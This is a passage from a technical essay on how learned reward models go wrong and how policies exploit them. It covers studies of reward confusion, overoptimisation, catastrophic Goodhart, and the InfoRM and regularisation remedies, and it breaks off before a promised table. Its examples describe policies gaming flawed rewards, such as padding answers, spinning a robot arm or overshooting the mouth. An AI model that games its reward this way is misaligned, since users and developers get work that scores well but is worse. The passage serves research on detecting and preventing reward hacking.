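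Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that ordinary ensembles handle underspecification badly because every member has the same bias towards simple functions. Their method, DivDis, trains the members to differ. If the training photos show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, a classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background could both fit the data perfectly. A photo of a cow in the desert would show which one is right.

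DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. It trains all the heads to fit the labelled data and to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting, such as animals on unfamiliar backgrounds. Maximising disagreement would not work as well, because two heads could use the same feature and still make opposite predictions on the new examples. After training, people label the few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

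Lee and colleagues tested this on photos in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-member ensemble reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4%. The labels helped far more once the heads had learned different features.

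On a dataset of faces with a weaker correlation, DivDis reached only 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 81.1% for an existing method, when the researchers tuned both for that measure. The models tested were classifiers, not reward models. To use the same approach for reward models, a developer would need unlabelled responses in which the rival cues predict different rewards. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of response, so the developer would probably have to repeat the process.

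Stuart Armstrong has proposed a related approach called concept extrapolation. When features that occurred together in training no longer do, the AI system should work out several ways to extend the original concept, then either act cautiously under all of them or ask people which one they meant.

### Asking for the comparison that matters

In the length example, comparing a 3,000-token answer with a 300-token one would quickly distinguish the two rewards. The short answer has about 2 chances in a trillion of being preferred under the reward that keeps rising, and a 50% chance under the one that levels off. If the annotator prefers the short answer, that choice provides about 38 bits of evidence for the reward that levels off, so two such choices outweigh the rising reward's 72-bit advantage. Comparing answers of 300 and 310 tokens would provide very little evidence, because the two rewards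 predict almost the same result. A developer would still want more than two labels, since annotators sometimes make mistakes.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing comparisons carefully can stop a reward model from learning a misleading cue. In three of the six small grid-world tasks they built, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agents in the data usually stop at the goal, still water predicts success, and the reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere.

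IMPEC keeps a ranked list of recorded attempts at the task. It chooses each new attempt using a network that represents uncertainty about its own weights, picking the one whose place in the ranking would reduce that uncertainty most. People then make a few comparisons to place the attempt in the list. Each placement implies how the new attempt compares with every other one in the list, so a list of 50 attempts with no ties yields 1,225 comparisons. The table shows the average true reward that policies earned after training on each learned reward.

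| Task | Standard method | Most informative pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

IMPEC did better than the standard method mainly because its reward models learned the misleading cue less often. Choosing the most informative pairs without building a ranking did worse than the standard method in four of the six tasks, so choosing informative pairs was not enough by itself. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noisy preferences.

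IMPEC can also choose only among recorded attempts. If none of them stops away from the goal, no comparison can distinguish still water from success, and the developer has to collect new behaviour first. Well-chosen comparisons don't correct annotators' systematic mistakes either. An annotator who is impressed by long answers will confirm the reward that keeps rising with length.

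## How optimisation turns reward errors into reward hacking

Optimisation can make a reward model's rare mistakes common, as with the overrated phrase in the earlier best-of-100 example. The resulting loss can be large even when the average error on the training data is tiny.

### From a small average error to a large regret

Suppose a reward model's scores differ from the intended reward by ε on average over the training distribution D. A policy π may give some responses much more often than they appear in D. If C is the largest value of π(y)/D(y) over all responses y, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most Cε.

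This limits the policy's regret, or shortfall from the best policy. A policy that maximises the learned reward scores at least as well on it as the best policy does. The reward model can overrate the trained policy by up to Cε and underrate the best policy by up to Cε, so

regret ≤ 2Cε

where C is large enough to cover both policies.

Suppose the reward model is exactly right about every response except one, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training responses. That response is worth −5, but the reward model scores it at 5. The best response is worth 4. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy trained without a KL penalty always gives the overrated response, so its regret is 9. Here C is 10,000, so the bound guarantees a regret of at most 1 only if the average error is below 0.00005.

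Fluri and colleagues have shown that low training error does not guarantee low regret. In the example, the guarantee fails because the bad response is rare in the training data. More generally, if a response has probability q in the data, a reward model can overrate it by ε/q while keeping its average error at ε. A low enough error would rule this out, but for language, a developer could not achieve or measure an error that low. There are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so in any dataset at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 would need an average error below 10⁻⁴⁷.

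This is a worst case, and simplicity bias makes some versions of it unlikely, because a smooth reward function can't easily be right about nearly everything and wildly wrong about one isolated response. It can still easily be wrong about a whole region that the data rarely cover, such as all very long answers, and one such region is enough for a policy to exploit.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

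How well a KL penalty protects against rare errors depends on how large those errors are.

The penalty works fairly well if errors under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that a policy at KL divergence K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The same inequality applies to errors, so at a KL divergence of 8, the average error can rise by at most 4σ.

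No such limit exists when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy except on rare occasions, when it produces an extremely overrated response.

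To see why, suppose a policy raises the chance of an error above x to 10/x. Those responses alone contribute at least 10 to its average error. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed error distribution. Under the reference policy, the chance of an error above x is 1/x² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case.

| Size of error | How often the policy makes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
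|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| above 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When reward errors have a heavy tail, a policy that exploits larger errors can gain the same average reward while departing less from the reference policy. It still behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its responses are on average no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

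They also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's average usefulness grow without limit if the error and the true usefulness of a response are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on the answers with the most padding.

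Even with light tails, a penalty can be too weak. Suppose a reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, and the reference policy's replies average 300 tokens and exceed n tokens with probability exp(−n/300). With a penalty of β = 4, the optimal policy's replies average 1,200 tokens. At β = 3 or below, the formula gives no finite average, and in practice the policy would write until it reached its token limit.

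To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Producing the best such string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the string was not a useful exploit.

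Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that catastrophic policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one, which may still improve the responses. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

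### Three robot tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how reward errors affect policies in simulated robot tasks, where the intended reward is known exactly. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

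For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of attempts, fitted a small neural network to these labels, and trained a new policy on the reward it learned. The network's input included everything needed to work out the true reward, and every label was correct.

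The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward. Each figure for a policy is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
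| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the policy that did worse. Reinforcement learning had therefore maximised the reward it was given, and the poor results came from the reward model.

In Feeding, the reward model learned a simple function that fits the data but is wrong. It used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, while the true reward depends on the distance between them. If s is the spoon's position along a line through the head, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, then a reward of −|s| is highest at the mouth. A reward of s is identical whenever s is negative, and most of the recorded attempts approached from the front. With the spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|s|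 is −10 but s is +10. The learned reward therefore encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The signed difference needs only one weight, while a ReLU network needs at least two units to compute an absolute value. This fits the idea that training favours simpler functions. However, Tien and colleagues did not measure complexity, and they attribute the error to the lack of attempts from behind.

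In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward were slightly more likely to have high joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm never spun nearly as fast in any recorded attempt as it did under the trained policy, and at that speed the small weight produced a huge score. In the test data, however, the reward model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones.

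Adding more data of the same kind did not reliably fix the problem. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy in all three tasks, but the policy's true reward rose from −153.0 to −27.4 in Feeding and fell from −13.3 to −42.7 in Reacher.

The method did better in HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run. With 7,140 comparisons, the policy earned a true reward of 2,968, against 3,447 for one trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to how simple the true reward is, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. A bias towards simple functions can help when the intended reward is very simple.

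### What made the robot rewards better or worse

**Distractor features.** Many of the inputs, such as the joint speeds in Reacher, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading signed difference was computed from positions that do affect the true reward.

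Tien and colleagues studied noise by simulating four kinds of imperfect annotator. One made more mistakes when two attempts were close in value, one gave less weight to the early part of each attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, even with the first annotator, who mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs.

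Testing on the training distribution did not reveal this. On that distribution in Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130). Across the experiments, a reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% could produce a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

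When the researchers hid the inputs that tracked the food, the learned reward encouraged the robot to bring the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. The success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same inputs hidden, so the policy did not need to see the food.

To scratch an itch properly, the robot must touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to check this, but it failed to learn the rule, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding one input, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion, greatly improved the policy. This input added no new information but made the intended reward much simpler to express. Tien and colleagues suspect that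 without it, the reward model had relied on cues that involved only a few inputs and held throughout an attempt.

Two common remedies did not work. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise states unlike the training data and penalised the policy for visiting them, but the policy learned to exploit that network too and became worse. They also collected fresh comparisons over 50 rounds, using ten new attempts from the latest policy in each round. The policies still performed poorly while the reward model's test error stayed very low. They describe this second test as preliminary.

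These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on a few dozen numbers, so a reward model built on a pretrained language model may be less likely to learn something as simple as the signed difference.

### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of overoptimisation in language models. These measurements require a huge number of judgements, so the researchers, at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

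They expressed the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The α term describes the initial improvement and the β term describes the eventual decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

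For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Most of the gain comes from the first ten candidates. Best-of-n moves away from the original policy slowly as n increases, since d grows only with the square root of log n. Reinforcement learning can move much further, although Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score.

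One of their example questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" but the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one rose again when the reward model chose from still more answers.

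Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for the two terms. If the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for high learned scores selects equally for quality and noise. Each extra point of learned score then brings half a point of gold score on average. This slows the improvement but never reverses it, so a falling gold score must have another cause. They think it comes mostly from responses outside the training distribution, where a cue like length no longer correlates with quality.

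Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods. In the worked example, halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak gold score to 2.5 and moves the peak to d = 5. Reaching that peak would take about 200 billion candidates. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Changing the policy mattered less than changing the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their policies were not capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warn that their formulas could fail for policies that are.

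The gold model's judgements were correct by definition, so the experiment left out the systematic mistakes that people make. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the preferences of easily fooled annotators would show no overoptimisation in this setup.

### What later studies add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimisation also occurs in methods like DPO, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

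Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad and colleagues later studied the same question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped them into 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models on sets ranging from 600 pairs to all 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates.

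This peak score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A fit to log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger models. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

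Because this growth is so slow, extra data protects only weakly against reward hacking. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, so the gain from optimisation rises by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. They prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

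σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. The formula suggests letting K grow in line with log(pM). Any less wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and any more risks overoptimisation.

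Under the independence assumption, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. The theoretical model therefore has no extrapolation or shortcuts, and its ideal reward model gives every unfamiliar response an average score. Real reward models extrapolate, which can let them learn more from each comparison but can also make them overrate responses that nobody compared. The formula limits how much a policy can gain but not how much it can lose. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which a policy trained on a plain fitted reward could fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward succeeded if the data covered the right responses.

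### Are smaller reward models safer?

Evidence from language models suggests that smaller reward models are less safe than larger ones. A developer might expect the opposite if training favours simple functions and simple functions extrapolate more safely.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, training the policy the same way with each. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer outputs. Output length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model, and that policy did best on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even after a correction for style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test, though the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding results. The 2024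 study of direct alignment methods similarly reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

Tien and colleagues found more mixed results. Increasing the size of the reward network helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance on the largest dataset first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse.

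The paper's appendix compares a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to one with three layers of 256 units. It reports EPIC distances from the true reward, so lower is better.

| Reward network | On the reward model's training distribution | On states visited during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network matched the true reward more closely where it had data, but less closely in the regions the policy visited. This is expected from the argument for simplicity, since the extra flexibility improved the fit but not the extrapolation.

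Pretraining probably explains much of the difference between the robot and language results. A larger robot network starts from random weights, so it can represent more functions but doesn't begin with better features. A larger pretrained language model usually does, which can make the intended reward simpler to compute.

The earlier two-feature example can illustrate this. Suppose preferred responses differ from rejected ones by 3 units of length in both a small and a large language model's representation. They differ in accuracy by only 0.5 in the small model's representation, but by 4 in the large one's. The table gives the smallest weights that separate every pair by a margin of 1.

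| Language model | Sum of squared weights | Accuracy's share of the margin | Margin when length and accuracy conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.108 | 3% | −0.95 |
| Large | 0.040 | 64% | +0.28 |

The large model has more parameters, but its learned reward has a smaller weight norm and is simpler by that measure. When the longer of two answers is wrong, the large model ranks the accurate answer higher, while the small model ranks the longer one higher. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how simple the learned function is.

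A small reward model's simplicity may also make it easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking arises partly because a reward model compresses complicated human aims into a single score, and they list limited model capacity as one cause of the compression. Very different responses can then receive the same score, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake that the model is too small to tell apart, and a policy will tend to produce whichever is easiest.

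The language results are also imperfect evidence about the effect of size. Gao and colleagues' gold model had the same architecture as the reward models they trained, so larger reward models may have scored better partly because they resembled it more. Larger reward models are also more accurate in general, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust whatever their size. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models that differ in pretrained knowledge as well as size, and it notes that the quirks of individual reward models matter a lot. Separating the effect of simplicity from that of knowledge would require reward models built on the same pretrained network that differ only in the complexity of the function they learn.

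## Reward models that are made simpler on purpose

Developers can add a constraint to a reward model's training and compare the result with an ordinary reward model built on the same pretrained network. Unlike comparing small and large models, this comparison holds pretrained knowledge fixed. Researchers have tried limiting the information a reward model keeps about its input, the scores it gives, how much its internal representations change during training, and the form of the reward function.

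### Limiting what the model keeps about its input

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model around an information bottleneck. Their model compresses its input X into a short list of numbers S and computes the score from S alone. If Y is the label recording which response people preferred, training tries to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term is large when S predicts the label. The second is large when S contains details of the input that the label does not account for, and β sets the size of the penalty for those details.

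Neither term is practical to compute for text, so the researchers use bounds. The model computes S from X without seeing the label, which implies that

I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y)

Penalising the whole of I(X; S) is therefore at least as strict as penalising I(X; S | Y). To bound I(X; S), the language model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in S, and training adds noise by drawing the number from that normal distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one, which for a single number is

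½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, the number is pure noise and the penalty is zero. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty, summed over all the numbers and averaged over inputs, is at least I(X; S).

The Bradley–Terry loss already measures how well the scores predict the labels, so it takes the place of the first term. The loss for one pair is then

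loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response) + β × (KL for preferred response + KL for rejected response)

### What the bottleneck improved

Miao and colleagues first used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people to provide preference labels. They trained reward models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised policies against these models. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. InfoRM also performed better when the prompts used for reinforcement learning came from a different dataset than the reward model's training data.

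Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained ordinary and InfoRM reward models from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. The table averages their results over the four language models.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
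| Anthropic Helpful, held-out | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless, held-out | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| RewardBench | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| RM-Bench | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 49.3% |
| HelpSteer | 59.3% | 61.6% |

The bottleneck made little difference on data from the training source and added about 2 points on other data. The gain was smallest on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell substance from style. If the bottleneck worked mainly by removing superficial cues, it should have helped most there.

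GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. With Llama2-7B on Anthropic Helpful, policies trained on InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against policies trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model widened InfoRM's lead on this test to 64.4% against 9.9%, but made the ordinary model much more competitive on Anthropic Harmless. There, the ordinary model with the penalty beat InfoRM without one by 37.8% to 29.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and narrowly on Llama3-8B. Some reward hacking on harmlessness prompts remained late in training.

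The 2024 paper also gives a bound on generalisation error that shrinks as S keeps less information about X. The bound applies to new examples from the training distribution, so it can't explain the gains on other datasets.

### Which cues survive the bottleneck

Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out information irrelevant to people's preferences. But the objective favours dropping any cue that adds more to the bottleneck penalty than it takes off the Bradley–Terry loss, whether the cue is a shortcut or a good reason to prefer an answer.

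This example uses β = 0.1, the value that worked best in their tuning. Suppose exactly one response in every pair contains a list, so recording whether a response has one takes 1 bit. Suppose also that in one pair out of 1,000, one response contains dangerous instructions, that people always reject that response, and that nothing else about those pairs predicts the label. The table shows each cue on its own, with losses and penalties in nats.

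| Cue | Loss saved per pair | Least penalty for recording it | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, preferred in 90% of pairs | 0.37 | 0.14 | Yes |
| List, preferred in 60% of pairs | 0.02 | 0.14 | No |
| Dangerous instructions, always rejected | 0.00069 | 0.00086 | No |

Recording a cue only roughly costs less but also saves less, and it doesn't change these answers.

The bottleneck drops the weak preference for lists, and something similar may explain the shorter answers. In Anthropic Helpful, the longer response wins in only 59% of pairs, so length may have been too weak a predictor to be worth encoding. The bottleneck keeps the strong preference for lists, although it could be just as mistaken. The bottleneck also drops the check for dangerous instructions, because the check rarely decides a comparison and the objective doesn't weight mistakes by the harm they would do. Losing this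 check lowers held-out accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, which a developer would be unlikely to notice.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not restore the check. Under minimum description length, enough data can justify a rare exception, because its description is counted only once. InfoRM's penalty applies to every pair, so the balance between the reduction in prediction loss and the added penalty is the same for any amount of data. Changing the mix of data does help. If dangerous instructions appeared in one pair out of 100, recording them would lower the prediction loss by 0.0069 nats and raise the penalty by 0.0063, so the check would be just worth keeping.

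### Hacked answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues also noticed that answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from ordinary answers in the compressed space. They had GPT-4 label an answer as hacked if it was too cautious, missed what the user wanted, or was repetitive. In a standard reward model's internal representation, outliers did not reliably match the answers labelled as hacked.

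They attribute the difference to how compact the compressed space is. The KL penalty draws ordinary responses towards a common centre, and the score depends only on a response's position in that space. If the score changes smoothly with position, only a response in an unusual position can get an unusually high score.

The 2025 version measures how unusual a position is with the Mahalanobis distance,

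D = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)]

where s is the compressed answer, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of compressed answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. The distance takes account of how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. Moving 0.5 from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. Euclidean distance would be 0.5 in both cases, and in the researchers' tests it separated hacked answers from normal ones poorly.

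During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues subtract γD from the reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. This distance penalty lets the policy reword its answers freely if their compressed versions stay in the usual range, whereas a KL penalty discourages any change in word probabilities. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone on Anthropic Harmless and lost 16.3%. The gain was smaller on Anthropic Helpful, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses, but InfoRM alone showed no obvious hacking there. The distance penalty also beat a KL penalty on the same InfoRM reward model, by 57.0% to 13.0% on Helpful and 30.0% to 24.2% on Harmless.

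Developers can also use the distance to decide when to stop training. If S has 128 numbers and ordinary answers are normally distributed, a typical answer has a distance of about 11 and only 1% exceed 13. Developers can track the share of answers above 13 and stop training when it rises sharply.

However, the distance reflects only differences that remain after compression. If a real citation and a made-up one have the same compressed version, an answer with the made-up citation is not an outlier and its score doesn't fall. GPT-4's instructions covered fairly visible kinds of hacking, so the experiments are weak evidence about convincing falsehoods. The penalty could also discourage an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good.

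### Penalising the average score

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame poor generalisation on the size of the hidden representation. In a standard reward model the score is

r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where w is the weight vector of the final layer, h is the hidden representation, and ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments ‖w‖ stayed close to 1 during training, while the differences between the hidden representations of preferred and rejected responses grew larger and more uneven. They therefore add a penalty, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

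λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula constrains something else. A batch with scores of 100 and −100 has an average of 0, so it incurs no penalty. They give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, while differentiating the formula gives every response in the batch the same push, proportional to the batch average. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the squared term equals

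(overall average score)² + (variance of the pair averages) / B

where a pair average is the mean of the two scores in a pair. The penalty limits how much these averages vary from pair to pair and puts no direct limit on the difference within a pair. With B = 1 it has the same form as the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to fix the level of their scores.

The penalty therefore mostly restrains the prompt-only term c(x), which has no effect on preferences. Shrinking c(x) can shorten the description of one particular reward function, but it does not change the simplest member of that function's equivalence class.

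The penalty still changed which responses the models preferred, perhaps because the same weights compute c(x) and everything else. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons labelled by another reward model. An ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the labelling model was 0.705 on new prompts, but only 0.587 when the responses to new prompts also came from unfamiliar language models. The penalised models agreed with the labelling model best, whether the prompts and the language models were familiar or new. Completely dividing out the size of the scores worked badly in every setting, so their size seems to carry useful information.

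They report results on RM-Bench, which has three settings. The better response has the plainer style in the hard setting, the same style as the worse response in the normal setting, and the more elaborate style in the easy setting.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
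| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty made the model rely less on style but no better at judging substance. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when the styles matched, and the gain on hard pairs came with a similar loss on easy ones. (The unpenalised model was another team's published checkpoint, but the trend also holds among the three penalised models.)

Making a reward model rely less on style may still be worthwhile, because a policy can easily change its style. When Hong and colleagues trained policies on 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty shortened answers by 40% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and raised the win rate by 7%.

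The penalised model was not simpler than the ordinary one by effective rank, the only measure of complexity reported. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a model's hidden representations use. The ordinary model's effective rank was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on the unfamiliar data in RM-Bench. The penalised model's was 33.5 on training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench, so it used more directions than the ordinary model on training data, and the number barely changed on unfamiliar data.

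### Keeping the language-modelling loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to protect what the language model already knows. A reward model's final layer normally starts with random weights, and training through it can distort the pretrained features. Yang and colleagues also keep the layer that predicts the next token, put both layers on top of the same hidden representation, and train them together:

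loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. The idea is to train the reward model so that a policy trying to exploit it would gain little. Working out the best such policy leads to text losses of this kind. However, the derivation assumes that the reward determines the policy, which isn't true in the practical method, so no guarantee from the derivation carries over.

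The table gives accuracies for reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot replies. The first row in each group is a model with its pretrained features left unchanged and only a small network trained on top of them.

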